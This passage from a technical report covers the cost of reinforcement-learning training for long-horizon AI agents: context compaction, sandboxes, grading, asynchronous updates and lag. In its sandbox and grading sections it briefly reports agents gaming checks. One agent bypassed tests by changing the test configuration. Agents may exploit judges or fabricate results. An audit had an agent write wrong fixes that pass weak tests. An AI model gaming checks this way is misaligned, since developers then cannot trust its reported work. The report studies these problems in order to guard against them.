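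The agent did not learn to do this well from the final reward alone. It left long tool outputs in the main context, or stayed in a branch after finishing its subtask. Sun and colleagues therefore added three penalties. Once the main context is more than half full, its tokens get a penalty of 1, except in turns that open a branch. Failed tool calls also get a penalty of 1. Tokens in a branch that strays from its subtask, as judged by another language model, get a penalty of 0.2. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents, these penalties cut the main context from about 22,000 tokens to 8,000, and the share of episodes that finished within the limit rose from 74% to 94%.

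All the agents below started from the same 36-billion-parameter model and trained by reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 327,000 tokens | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries when the window is full | 32,000 tokens, 10 summaries | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, final reward only | 32,000 tokens, 10 branches | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, with penalties | 32,000 tokens, 10 branches | 62.0% | 58.0% |

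The folding agent answered 12 more of 150 search questions correctly than the agent with the full history, but it solved only 3 more of 500 coding tasks, which is too small a difference to count as an improvement. The coding result is still useful because the folding agent matched the other with a context window a tenth as long. Training steps also took longer with the full history. The penalties explain more than half of the advantage in search, so folding alone gives a smaller gain than the headline result.

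### Memory agents and chunked training

Some agents compress their context at every turn instead of waiting for it to fill up. In *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes a new internal state each turn, combining the old one with the latest tool result, and the harness deletes the rest. For the training update, the trainer joins the turns into one sequence, and a mask stops each token from attending to text the harness had already deleted when that token was generated.

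Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs of questions and tested it on sets of sixteen. It scored 3.5 times as high as a model twice its size without this training, and used 3.7 times less memory. Compared with the best agent that kept its full history, it used only 1.27 times less memory but ran 1.78 times faster. These tasks suit a small memory because an agent can forget nearly everything about a question once it has the answer. Debugging is harder with a small memory because an observation from the first hour may become important in the fifth.

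*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to long documents. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and rewrites a 1,024-token memory after each piece, so total computation grows only in proportion to the document's length. In training, every memory update receives the advantage computed from the final answer. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version on documents of about 60,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 81% on texts of 7,000 tokens to 72% on texts of 3.5 million, while the ordinary models in the comparison were all below 15% by 448,000. However, the model can tell what to keep because it has the question while it reads, and an agent exploring an unfamiliar program often can't tell what it will need.

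RC3, Yang and colleagues' method, compresses the context only during training, and the agent has its full context in use. RC3 splits each search episode into chunks. At each boundary, the harness keeps the question, the plan from the first step and the last few turns of reasoning, and drops all the raw tool responses. Yang and colleagues argue that the model's reasoning already contains what matters from a web page. When they removed all but the last five tool results from a trained search agent's context, its score on 103 questions went from 72.0% to 73.5%, a difference of one or two questions.

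They report that RC3 nearly matches training on full episodes of 128,000 tokens at about twice the speed. However, an agent trained on short contexts may do worse with long ones. Li and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their compaction-trained GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% with compaction but 61.8% in a single window of 160,000 tokens. Dropping tool responses may also do more harm in coding, where the agent often needs the exact text of a file, though it can usually open the file again.

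### What summaries lose

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of the loss from compaction because it keeps the total episode length fixed. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model with either a single window of 128,000 tokens or a window of 32,000 and up to three compactions. With only the final reward, compaction lowered the score from 63.8% to 58.2% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 55.5% to 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified.

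On the coding tasks, training raised the score by 5.7 points with the full window but by only 1 point with compaction. Jiang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the final reward, which is a noisy signal for any one summary because many later actions also affect the result. The search tasks support this explanation, since their episodes were shorter (about 23 tool calls, compared with 159 in coding) and training with compaction raised the score by 17.5 points.

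Li and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their GLM-4.5-Air scored 66.4% after training with an 80,000-token window and up to three compactions, and 64.0% after training and testing with a single 160,000-token window. But the agent with compaction could use twice as many tokens in total, up to 320,000. Compaction loses information, but it can still be worthwhile if it lets the agent work for longer than would otherwise be practical.

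RECAP recovers part of the loss with a second signal. After a compaction, the training program calculates how likely the model was to write each token given the summary, and how likely it would have been given the original text. The token's extra advantage is

log [ π(a | original text) / π(a | summary) ]

The signal for each token is positive if the original text would have made that token more likely than the summary did. The summary gets a lower reward the more the token probabilities it produces differ from those produced by the original text. Together, these signals raised the scores to 62.8% in search and 51.1% in coding, recovering most of the loss in search and half of the loss in coding. The method needs no extra episodes, but the model must process the original text together with the segment that follows. With compaction at 200,000 tokens, this could require a context window of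 nearly 400,000 tokens.

Li and colleagues tested how much the summaries matter by keeping the working agent the same and changing only the model that wrote them. The score ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. If a summary leaves out a file path, an error message or a command that already failed, the agent has to make extra tool calls to discover it again. In RECAP, the agents with better summaries made fewer tool calls and solved more tasks.

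*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) also reports that smaller windows make agents less consistent. As the window shrinks, an agent's chance of succeeding in all three attempts falls faster than its chance of succeeding at least once. The agent can still solve the task, but its success depends more on what the summary happened to keep. In group-relative training, some of the difference between successful and failed attempts would then come from luck, and the update would credit or blame every other decision in the episode for it.

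An agent can preserve details by writing them to a file, or recover them by searching the record of its earlier work. Chengxi Taylor, president of the training company General Reasoning, recommends both alongside learned compaction in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026). She also warns that archives that carry results over to later work can change what a task tests. If an archive already contains the answer, an agent can score well by looking it up, and training will then reinforce the lookup instead of the work the task was meant to teach.

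## The cost of running environments and grading results

The costs discussed so far come from running and updating the model. A coding agent also needs a computer to run its commands, and a grader has to check what it produced. Developers pay for part of this once per episode and for the rest by the hour.

### One coding episode outside the model

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that usually runs on ordinary processors rather than on the accelerators that hold the model. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that starts and stops these sandboxes for training at Amazon. Each task comes with a description of a bug, the code before the fix, a set of tests and an image, which is a package of the files and software the task needs. Starting a sandbox takes about 4 seconds if the machine already has the image and about 17 seconds if it has to download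 the image first.

The agent then runs commands and edits files. The service adds only about 2 milliseconds to each command. Between commands, the sandbox must keep its files and running programs, so it stays open while the model generates the next action. In two of Amazon's training campaigns, sandboxes spent 74–91% of the time they were open waiting for the model. In another sample, they used about 10% of the processor time and 2% of the memory reserved for them.

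When the agent stops, the training program applies the agent's code changes in a second sandbox and runs the tests there. It leaves out any changes to the test configuration, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. It then deletes both sandboxes, though this step can fail. In one stress test, the training program stopped waiting for sandboxes that were slow to start, and 5,904 of them stayed open until the whole job ended.

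Starting and deleting the environment and grading the result each happen once per episode, however long it lasts. A 17-second start takes up 3% of the short episode in the running example and 0.06% of the long one. The cost of the reserved processors and memory grows with the episode's duration, and the overhead of sending commands grows with the number of turns.

The work lost to sandbox failures can grow faster than the length of the episode. Suppose a sandbox has a 1% chance of failing in any hour. About 0.2% of the short episodes would fail, and about 8% of the long ones, and each failure could waste hours of work instead of minutes. The expected waste therefore grows roughly with the square of the episode's length. A developer can limit it by saving the sandbox's state at intervals, but this takes extra engineering. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained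 with software that sets unfinished episodes aside and resumes them later, so they had to keep each sandbox with its half-finished edits. They didn't find a way to recover a sandbox that failed in the meantime, so they counted the attempt as a failure.

### Four kinds of sandbox

In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of running the same commands: single containers, which share the operating system of the machine they run on; containers managed by the cluster software Kubernetes; sandboxes hosted by a specialist company; and full virtual machines in the cloud. They ran each test 100 times and left out the time for generation and grading.

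For a minimal task, the time from requesting an environment to running the first command was up to 110 times longer with virtual machines, the slowest option, than with hosted sandboxes, the fastest. When the task also included downloading a code repository, applying a patch and running tests, the gap between the two shrank to a factor of 1.9.

The fastest sandbox ran a fixed sequence of 150 actions in 23.4 seconds, and the slowest took 42.5. A million such episodes would take 6,495 worker-hours on the fastest and 11,811 on the slowest. At a typical price of $0.33 per sandbox-hour, the 5,316 hours saved are worth only about $1,800, or less than a fifth of a cent per episode. In the running example, the same gap per action would add about four minutes to the long episode's eight hours. The choice of sandbox matters more if expensive accelerators sit idle during the delay.

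Authors who all work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, recommend keeping environments ready before the agent needs them. Yan and colleagues tested this for grading sandboxes in three pairs of training runs. Keeping sandboxes ready cut the typical wait from 6.2 seconds to 0.12 but reserved about 2.5 times as many processor-hours. After the first update, the difference in training speed was too small to distinguish from chance. Amazon now creates sandboxes on demand by default.

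### Slow starts and limited capacity

Environments occasionally start very slowly, which average times don't show. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, measured the training of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent. A normal training step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, the weight update 23% and starting the environments 15%. When environments failed to start properly, the average step took 513 seconds, and starting them took up 78% of the time spent running episodes.

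Such failures occurred in about one in ten steps of Alibaba's production training. Starting an environment could take hundreds of seconds, mainly because many machines were downloading images over the same network or launching containers on the same disks. *LEGO-RL* (2026) similarly reports that setup and grading for coding agents were quick on average but occasionally very slow.

Alibaba reduced the problem by storing copies of the images closer to the machines, after which more than 99.99% of starts took under a minute. In the running example, with 1,024 starts per update, one slow start in 10,000 would still affect about one update in ten. Whether the other episodes must wait for the slow one depends on how the developer schedules training.

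Longer episodes require more sandboxes at once to finish updates at the same rate, though they don't require more starts per update. To complete 1,024 episodes every hour, a developer needs about 171 open sandboxes for the short episodes and 8,192 for the long ones. When Chen, Cheang and Patel ran 960 episodes at once, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour to start. The cause was a limit on their account with the sandbox provider Modal, and the problem went away after Modal raised the limit.

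Large developers can run far more sandboxes at once. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a system that supports over 10,000, and Amazon's service reached 11,858, but each of Amazon's had only a tenth of a processor core. Amazon normally reserves 8 GB of memory for a coding task, and at that size 21 sandboxes fit on one of its 96-core machines. The long episodes would therefore need about 390 such machines.

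### The price of an update

The sandbox company E2B charges $0.000014 per second for each virtual processor core and $0.0000045 per second for each gigabyte of memory, according to *slime coding agent rl status*, a set of notes on training a coding agent. A sandbox with four cores and 8 GB therefore costs about $0.33 an hour. The table compares sandbox costs at this rate with the cost of generation at Kimi's list prices for K3.

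| Invented example, per update | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes started for the agents | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Sandbox-hours | 171 | 8,192 |
| Cost of sandboxes | $57 | $2,700 |
| Cost of generation | $920 | $44,000 |

The sandboxes cost about 6% as much as generation in both cases, because clock time and tokens both grow by a factor of 48 in the example. Renting whole machines would be cheaper. Yan and colleagues give an Amazon list price for October 2026 of $4.75 an hour for a 96-core machine, or about $0.23 an hour for each of 21 sandboxes. They estimate that sandboxes in three of Amazon's campaigns cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the accelerators. Those accelerators also computed the updates, so these percentages aren't directly comparable to the 6%, but ordinary coding sandboxes are a small part of the total cost in both estimates.

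The sandbox's share of the cost would be higher for an agent that spends most of its time on slow builds or tests, because the sandbox charge continues while the model generates nothing. It would be much higher if the sandbox needed its own accelerator, which agents that do machine-learning research need for their experiments. Amazon's list price for an NVIDIA B200 is about $20 an hour, 60 times the price of the E2B sandbox.

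### Grading by tests, judges and experiments

Tests are usually the cheapest way to grade an episode. Their running time depends on the code they check, not on how long the agent worked. If the tests take five minutes, grading adds 85 sandbox-hours to each update in the running example, which increases sandbox time by 50% for the short episodes but only 1% for the long ones. Even so, tests can slow training down. Yan and colleagues traced the episodes each update was waiting for and found that running their tests took 8–11% of the total step time with one set of tests and 38% with two.

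For an explanation or a research report, there may be no test to run. A developer can instead give a language model a rubric (a list of criteria with points for each) and ask it to score the result. KLong also uses a model as a judge. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes judges and rubrics as easier to write than executable checks but also easier for the agent to exploit.

A judge's cost depends on how much it reads. At K3's price of $3 per million input tokens, reading a whole episode would cost $0.30 in the short case and $14.40 in the long one, a third of the cost of generating it. The long episode also wouldn't fit in the judge's context window, so the judge would have to read it in parts. Reading only the finished work avoids most of this cost, but the judge may then miss that the agent copied the answer or made up a result.

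A judge with its own accelerators can spend most of its time idle. Gao and colleagues reserved four accelerators for a 7-billion-parameter judge and found that the accelerators were busy only 7.4% of the time, because work arrived in bursts as episodes finished. In another experiment, they moved the judge to a shared pool and used its four accelerators for generation. The time to run a batch of episodes fell from 158 seconds to 77, though part of this gain came from extra hardware, since the comparison doesn't count the accelerators in the shared pool. Sharing is especially useful for long episodes, because a judge that reads only the final results does the same amount of work per update but has more time between updates.

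Some results can only be graded by running an experiment. If an agent claims to have found a better way to train a model, the grader has to train a model that way and measure its performance. It can't rely on the number the agent reports, because the agent may have made a mistake or learned that a false number earns a reward. Repeating the experiment takes as long as the original did, which may be most of the time the agent spent on the task.

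Suppose the long episode ends with a four-hour training run on one B200. Repeating that run to grade all 1,024 episodes takes 4,096 accelerator-hours and costs about $82,000 at Amazon's list price, nearly twice as much as generation. The agents' own runs would have cost about another $82,000. If results vary by chance, the grader may need to repeat each run several times, though the repeats can run in parallel. A developer can shorten the experiment or use a smaller model, but the agent then learns to do well on the reduced version, and the improvement may disappear at full scale.

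### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Executable checks also sometimes accept incorrect work. The data company Snowflake audited 21,099 tasks from three public collections while developing Arctic-SWE, its system for training coding agents. Standard validation confirms that a task's tests fail before the correct patch is applied and pass afterward. Snowflake also gave an agent the correct patch, the tests and a command line, and asked it to write a plausible but wrong fix that would pass the tests. The agent succeeded on 5,351 of the 17,861 tasks that had passed standard validation, or 30%.

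One of these tasks is to rename a class from EnumMeta to EnumType. The tests check only that the name EnumType exists, so adding one line that makes it an alias for the old class is enough to pass all 20. The total depends on what the auditing agent judged to be wrong, but it could also be too low because the agent may have missed some ways to pass.

Snowflake then strengthened the tests for 4,889 tasks and trained one model with the old tests and another with the new ones. The model trained with the stronger tests scored higher on separate tasks at every checkpoint, and its score after 200 updates beat the other model's best score in 350. This improvement offsets some of the audit's cost, since a developer can run the audit once per task and then use the better tests for every attempt. Longer tasks may need more auditing because they tend to have more requirements to check.

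Arctic-SWE also ends an episode with a reward of zero the first time the agent produces an invalid format, repeats a tool call or exhausts its budget. Many harnesses instead correct a malformed tool call or return a hint, and if the episode later succeeds, the update reinforces the malformed call along with everything else. Arctic-SWE also requires the agent to explicitly submit its work. In a test on 160 tasks, training with the zero-reward rule reached a success rate of 74.5% but later collapsed. After Snowflake also began checking the model's raw output, before any software could repair it, the success rate held at around 80%.

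Ending an episode at the first invalid call saves the cost of finishing a bad episode, but it cuts off a much larger share of long episodes than short ones. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making an invalid call on each turn, the rule ends about 4% of 40-turn episodes and 85% of 1,920-turn episodes. A developer training on eight-hour episodes would first need a more reliable model, or would need a smaller penalty for each error.

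### Environments that developers cannot copy or speed up

A developer can start 16 identical copies of a code repository and delete them afterwards, but this is much harder with a live website. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of a thousand agents practising the same purchase on Amazon, which would soon detect and block them. Developers can build copies of common websites and applications, but he says this currently takes a lot of labour. He thinks this difficulty helps explain why agents have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding, along with other causes, such as a shortage of good visual training data. He expects the problem to ease once AI systems can build accurate copies themselves.

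Group-relative training especially needs copies of the environment because it compares attempts that start from the same situation. If the first agent on a live shopping site buys the last item in stock, the second faces a different task. Its lower score then reflects both its decisions and the order of the attempts.

Laboratory work adds a delay that faster computers cannot remove. If a cell culture takes three days to grow, an agent has to wait three days for the result. One update of the running example would need 1,024 cultures, each with its own materials and incubator space. The developer can grow them in parallel if it has enough equipment, but the results still take at least three days.

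Waiting for people causes similar delays. An agent that needs five replies from someone who takes four hours to send each one will wait 20 hours, even if its own work takes a few minutes. The developer can pause the sandbox to save most of its cost, but the episode still takes most of a day. People also remember earlier attempts, so the same person can't give 16 agents the same starting point. A language model can play the person and answer in seconds, but the agent may then learn to exploit patterns in the model's replies. Live users give real replies, but usually to only one attempt at each request.

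Patel's hardest examples are building a business, winning a court case and helping a candidate win an election. Each result may take months or years, and the developer can't rerun the election with one decision changed to find out whether that decision mattered.

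## Waiting time and how training proceeds around unfinished episodes

Waiting for a cell culture or an election makes an episode longer, and adding chips doesn't shorten the wait. It does little to shorten the agent's own work either, because the agent must read the result of each command before choosing the next, and a language model must generate each token before starting the next. Splitting the model across more chips produces each token somewhat faster, but eventually the chips spend most of their time exchanging data. Extra chips are therefore mainly useful for running more episodes at once.

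### The minimum time for a training run

In synchronous training, the next batch of episodes can't start until every episode in the current one has finished and the training program has computed the update. If each batch takes time T, a run of N updates takes at least

N × T

In the running example, 100 updates take about 17 hours with short episodes and 800 hours, or 33 days, with long ones. Grading and computing the updates take additional time.

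Some runs have far more updates. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 updates on mathematics problems. Synchronous training would take 51 days to complete that many updates with the short episodes and almost seven years with the long ones.

More chips can reduce N to some extent, because running more episodes per update makes each update less noisy, so the model may need fewer updates. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) compared batches of 1,024 and 4,096 episodes per update when training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Judging by the number of episodes in each run, the larger batches took about 1,500 updates instead of 1,950, and the score on a 500-problem test rose from 81% to 84.6%. The run with larger batches probably needed even fewer updates to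 reach 81%, but in total it used three times as many episodes.

### Slow episodes and partial rollouts

A synchronous batch takes as long as its slowest episode, so accelerators that finish early sit idle. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao et al., 2025) describes a training system that avoids this idle time. The paper's conference slides give the example of a batch in which most episodes take 10 minutes and one takes two hours, which leaves most of the accelerators idle for 110 minutes.

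A few slow episodes can greatly lengthen training if each update waits for every episode in its batch. Suppose 1 in 1,000 episodes takes two hours instead of 10 minutes. The total work rises by only about 1%, but 64% of batches of 1,024 would contain at least one slow episode, so 100 updates would take about 134 hours instead of 17.

Chen, Cheang and Patel saw a delay of this size while training a 235-billion-parameter model on coding tasks. On the ninth update, one episode took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours. The accelerators that computed the updates were idle for 30–60% of the run.

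While one agent waits for a tool, its accelerator can generate tokens for another. Tunix, a training library from Google, schedules episodes this way. This makes better use of the hardware, but the slowest episode takes just as long.

A developer can also start more episodes than an update needs and discard the unfinished ones once enough have finished. In another run, Chen, Cheang and Patel discarded 60% of the episodes they started. Discarding episodes wastes computation and can distort what the model learns. If hard tasks take longer, the update contains too few of them, and the model is not rewarded for long attempts that would have succeeded.

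Partial rollouts let training proceed without discarding unfinished episodes. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, January 2025) presented this method when Moonshot was training on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each episode can generate only a fixed number of tokens per round. The training program uses the finished episodes for an update and stores the others, which the updated model continues in the next round. According to the project page, this avoids generating the earlier text again. If each round lasted 10 minutes, a two-hour episode would spread over 12 rounds without delaying any of them.

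Resuming an episode is harder when the agent works in a sandbox. In Chen, Cheang and Patel's experiment with paused episodes, the updated model had to continue from an older version's half-finished edits, which the updated model might not have made itself. They suspect that these edits contributed to the agent's low success rate, but they did not test the effect separately. The software also deleted the KV cache of every paused episode, so the model had to process the whole context again.

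### Generating and training at the same time

Fu and colleagues run generation and training at the same time on separate accelerators, using three-quarters of them for generation. Finished episodes go to a grader and then into a buffer. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the training accelerators compute an update and send the new weights to the generating accelerators. These interrupt their episodes, load the weights and recompute the KV cache before continuing. On four machines, the interruptions raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with waiting for the longest answer to finish.

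Training continues during generation, so by the time the training program uses an episode, the model version that generated it may be several updates old. The number of updates since that version is called the episode's policy lag.

The table shows Fu and colleagues' training times for the same number of steps on the same number of NVIDIA H800 accelerators. Verl, a widely used training system, ran synchronously.

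| Model and task | Accelerators | AReaL | AReaL, synchronous version | verl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 128 | 14.8 hours | 41.0 hours | 33.6 hours |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 192 | 25.4 hours | 57.7 hours | 52.1 hours |
| 14 billion, coding | 256 | 21.9 hours | 48.8 hours | 44.4 hours |
| 32 billion, coding | 384 | 31.1 hours | 51.1 hours | 46.4 hours |

The paper's headline speed-up of 2.77 times, from the first row, compares AReaL with its own synchronous version. Compared with verl, the speed-up is 2.3 times for the smallest model and 1.5 times for the largest, though the verl times are estimates from its measured throughput. AReaL's final scores were about the same as those of its synchronous version, or slightly better. Every task required a single answer of at most 32,000 tokens, so these results don't measure how much time AReaL would save in training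 agents with slow tools.

PipelineRL also changes the weights during an episode, but keeps the old KV cache instead of recomputing it. Piché and colleagues found that this moved the model's output only slightly further from what the current weights would produce. Keeping the cache could save substantial computation in long episodes. With hourly updates, the running example would otherwise recompute a context of about 100,000 tokens eight times, processing another 800,000 tokens, a sixth of the episode's total.

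On 128 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, PipelineRL reached the same scores about twice as fast as a conventional system that generated enough episodes for 32 updates at a time. The speedup is approximate because Piché and colleagues ran the conventional system on fewer accelerators and estimated its speed on 128. Conventional training became unstable when they generated enough episodes for 64 updates at a time.

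Cursor trained Composer 2 in a similar way. After each update, the training program sent only the changes in the weights, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts at a handful of gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. This let Cursor generate episodes in data centres in the United States and Europe. Cursor also saved copies of the sandboxes' memory so that a hardware failure wouldn't force a long episode to start again. The report doesn't give a figure for any speed-up.

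In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each generator instead finishes its current small batch before loading new weights. This avoids recomputing the cache and keeps each episode to a single model version. This approach makes sense for short answers, but with eight-hour episodes a generator could be using weights eight hours old.

Running generation and training in parallel keeps all the hardware busy only if both work at matching speeds. When Chen, Cheang and Patel trained GLM-5 with 128 accelerators for generation and 128 for training, the training accelerators spent 74% of the time waiting. On 55% of the tasks, all 16 attempts succeeded, so those attempts contributed nothing to the update.

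### How much time asynchronous training can save

Suppose that training tolerates a lag of at most k updates. During an episode of duration T, the training program can then make at most k updates, or one every T/k. A run of N updates takes about

N × T / k

plus an initial wait for the first episodes to finish. In AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons*, Chengxi Taylor says that General Reasoning normally finds a lag of up to eight updates acceptable in its own training. With k = 8, the long episodes in the running example allow one update an hour, so 100 updates take about 100 hours instead of 800. The initial wait adds seven hours.

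To save this time, the developer needs 8,192 episodes running at once instead of 1,024. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with four long episodes per H200, that means 2,048 chips instead of 256. Either way, generation takes about 205,000 chip-hours. By contrast, the speed-ups Fu and colleagues measured came from using the same number of chips more efficiently. Once the run reaches its maximum lag, adding chips allows larger batches but doesn't make updates more frequent.

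AReaL enforces the maximum by limiting how many episodes can start. If M is the number of episodes started so far, including the new one, B is the batch size and i is the number of updates made, a new episode can start only if

⌊(M − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + k

where the brackets mean rounding down. With B = 1,024 and k = 8, up to 9,216 episodes can start before the first update. That is one batch for the first update, with no lag, and eight more for the updates after it.

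In group-relative training, T is the duration of the slowest attempt in a group, because the training program needs all the scores to compute the advantages. Attempts that finish early become more stale while they wait. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up while finished episodes wait for training, and tests a method that discards some of the stalest episodes. On mathematics tasks, the method performed better than ordinary asynchronous training and kept most of the speed-up. Better scheduling can reduce the waiting, but the lag from generation depends on how long the episode takes and how often the weights change.

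Even with k = 8, very long episodes make training slow. If each episode takes two weeks, the training program can make one update every 42 hours, so 100 updates take 175 days. Taylor warns that accelerators would sit idle during these waits. A developer can reduce the idle time by assigning fewer chips to training, but the run still takes 175 days unless the updates begin before the episodes end.

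### Importance weighting and clipping

An older version of the model chooses some actions more often, and others less often, than the current version would. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each token's term in the policy gradient by

ρ = π_now(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

If the old version gave a token a probability of 20% and the current version gives it 30%, then ρ is 1.5. The token appears less often in the old episodes than it would in new ones, so each appearance gets extra weight.

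An exact correction for a whole episode would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, but the product quickly becomes unusable as episodes get longer. If every token were 0.001% more likely under the current model, the product would be about 1.65 for the short episode's 50,000 generated tokens and about 26 billion for the long episode's 2.4 million. A simpler method weights each token by its own ratio. This corrects for how likely the current model is to choose an action in a given situation, but not for how likely it is to reach that situation. For example, the current model might never have made the edits that an older version left in the sandbox.

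A single token's ratio can also be large, so developers limit its influence. Piché and colleagues cap the weights at 5. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method on which GRPO builds, instead uses

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, A = +0.75 and ρ = 1.5, the second term is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9. This is the smaller of the two and doesn't depend on the current weights, so the token has no effect on the update. The aim is to stop a single batch from changing the model too much.

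Lag interferes with this rule, because ρ may already have reached 1.5 through earlier updates that used other episodes. Fu and colleagues therefore apply the clipping relative to the weights just before the current training step. With π_prev for those weights and u = π_now / π_prev, their objective for each token is

(π_prev / π_old) × min(uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The first factor corrects for the lag, and the clipping limits only the change made in the current step.

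Khatri and colleagues compared a common version of PPO's clipping with a method that caps each token's importance weight but still lets the token affect the update. They estimated that the capped version would approach a substantially higher score with unlimited computation.

The probabilities can differ even without any lag, because the generating and training software round numbers differently. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by using higher precision in the model's final layer, which raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Composer 2 uses only some of its components, called experts, for each token, so Cursor records which ones were active during generation and uses the same ones in training. Some of the damage developers attribute to lag may come from such numerical differences.

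### How much lag harms learning

Fu and colleagues varied the maximum lag while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The table compares ordinary PPO with their modified objective on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and on MATH 500, a broader set of 500 problems.

| Maximum lag | AIME, ordinary | AIME, modified | MATH 500, ordinary | MATH 500, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
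| 0 | 42.0% | – | 89.2% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% | 87.1% | 88.1% |

With the modified objective, a maximum lag of 8 lowered the AIME score by one point and left the MATH 500 score unchanged. With ordinary PPO, the score collapsed at a lag of 4 but was much better at 8. That pattern would be odd for a real effect of lag and probably reflects chance in single runs. AReaL measures lag in training steps, each of which contains several weight updates, so its maximum lag of 8 is more permissive than the maximum of 8 in the running example.

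Khatri and colleagues also tried several maximum lags and found that 8 worked best. Their version of PipelineRL reached about the same performance ceiling as conventional asynchronous training with less computation.

Piché and colleagues' results suggest that the maximum lag can be a misleading measure. Some of the tokens in their training were more than 50,000 episodes old, or about 49 updates. They measured how far the data had drifted from the current model with the effective sample size,

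(Σw)² / (n Σw²)

where w is an importance weight and n is the number of weights. It equals 1 if all the weights are equal, and 0.8 if half of them are 1.5 and half are 0.5. By this measure, PipelineRL's data had drifted about as far as those of the conventional system with only eight updates per batch, because changing the weights during an episode makes only its early tokens very old.

With hourly updates in the running example, the tokens from the first hour would be about eight updates old when training uses them, and those from the last hour would be at most one update old. If the average lag is what matters, the developer might be able to update twice as often and finish 100 updates in about 50 hours. But the oldest tokens contain the agent's early decisions, which often determine what it does for the rest of the episode. Piché and colleagues leave open when the high lag of early tokens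 does harm.

None of these experiments tested eight-hour agent episodes, and General Reasoning's limit of eight comes from its own experience, so k = 8 is an assumption in the running example. The right value also depends on how much each update changes the model. Training could tolerate more lag if each update were smaller, but the model would need more updates, which could cancel the saving.

### Faster episodes

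Reducing the episode length T speeds up training at any tolerated lag k. Amazon's sandboxes spent most of their time waiting for the model, so faster generation could help a lot. If generation takes up 80% of an 8-hour episode, doubling its speed shortens the episode to 4.8 hours, and 100 updates with k = 8 take about 60 hours instead of 100. Even if generation were instant, the 1.6 hours of tool time per episode would keep the total at about 20 hours.

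In speculative decoding, a small, fast model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together, which can be faster than generating them one at a time. But training keeps changing the main model, so the small model's predictions may get worse. The 2026 survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites work that trains the small model along with the main one. The survey also covers generating with 8-bit numbers, which reduces the data the chip must read but can widen the mismatch between the generation and training software.

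A developer can also run fewer episodes on each chip. Each token then takes less time because the chip reads fewer caches, but running the same number of episodes requires more chips. Piché and colleagues recommend the smallest generation batch that still supplies enough data for training.

Making several tool calls in one turn, as Composer 2 learned to do, also shortens an episode. If that cut the long episode from 1,920 turns to 1,440 without lengthening each turn, the episode would take six hours instead of eight. Parallel subagents can save more time when parts of a task are independent. An agent still has to make calls in order when each depends on the result of the last.

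### Slower experiments

Developers also run many smaller experiments to choose a training method. They can run some in parallel, but they can't plan a follow-up experiment until they have the earlier results. With k = 8, ten successive experiments of 100 updates each would take about 21 hours with the short episodes and six weeks with the long ones, not counting the initial waits.

Khatri and colleagues tried to predict the results of long runs from their early stages. They fitted the curve

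R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where R is the score after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. Stopping halfway would have cut the wait in half.

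They also limited most experiments to 12,288 tokens of reasoning to get results faster, and later confirmed that their predictions held at 32,768 tokens. Even so, the study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Some methods that did well with little computation did worse with more, and others became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, so very short experiments could have led them to choose the wrong method. If their 7,400-update run had used the long episodes with k = 8, it would have taken about 10 months, and they would have needed at least five months to discover a problem that appeared only in the second half.

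## What theory says about longer horizons

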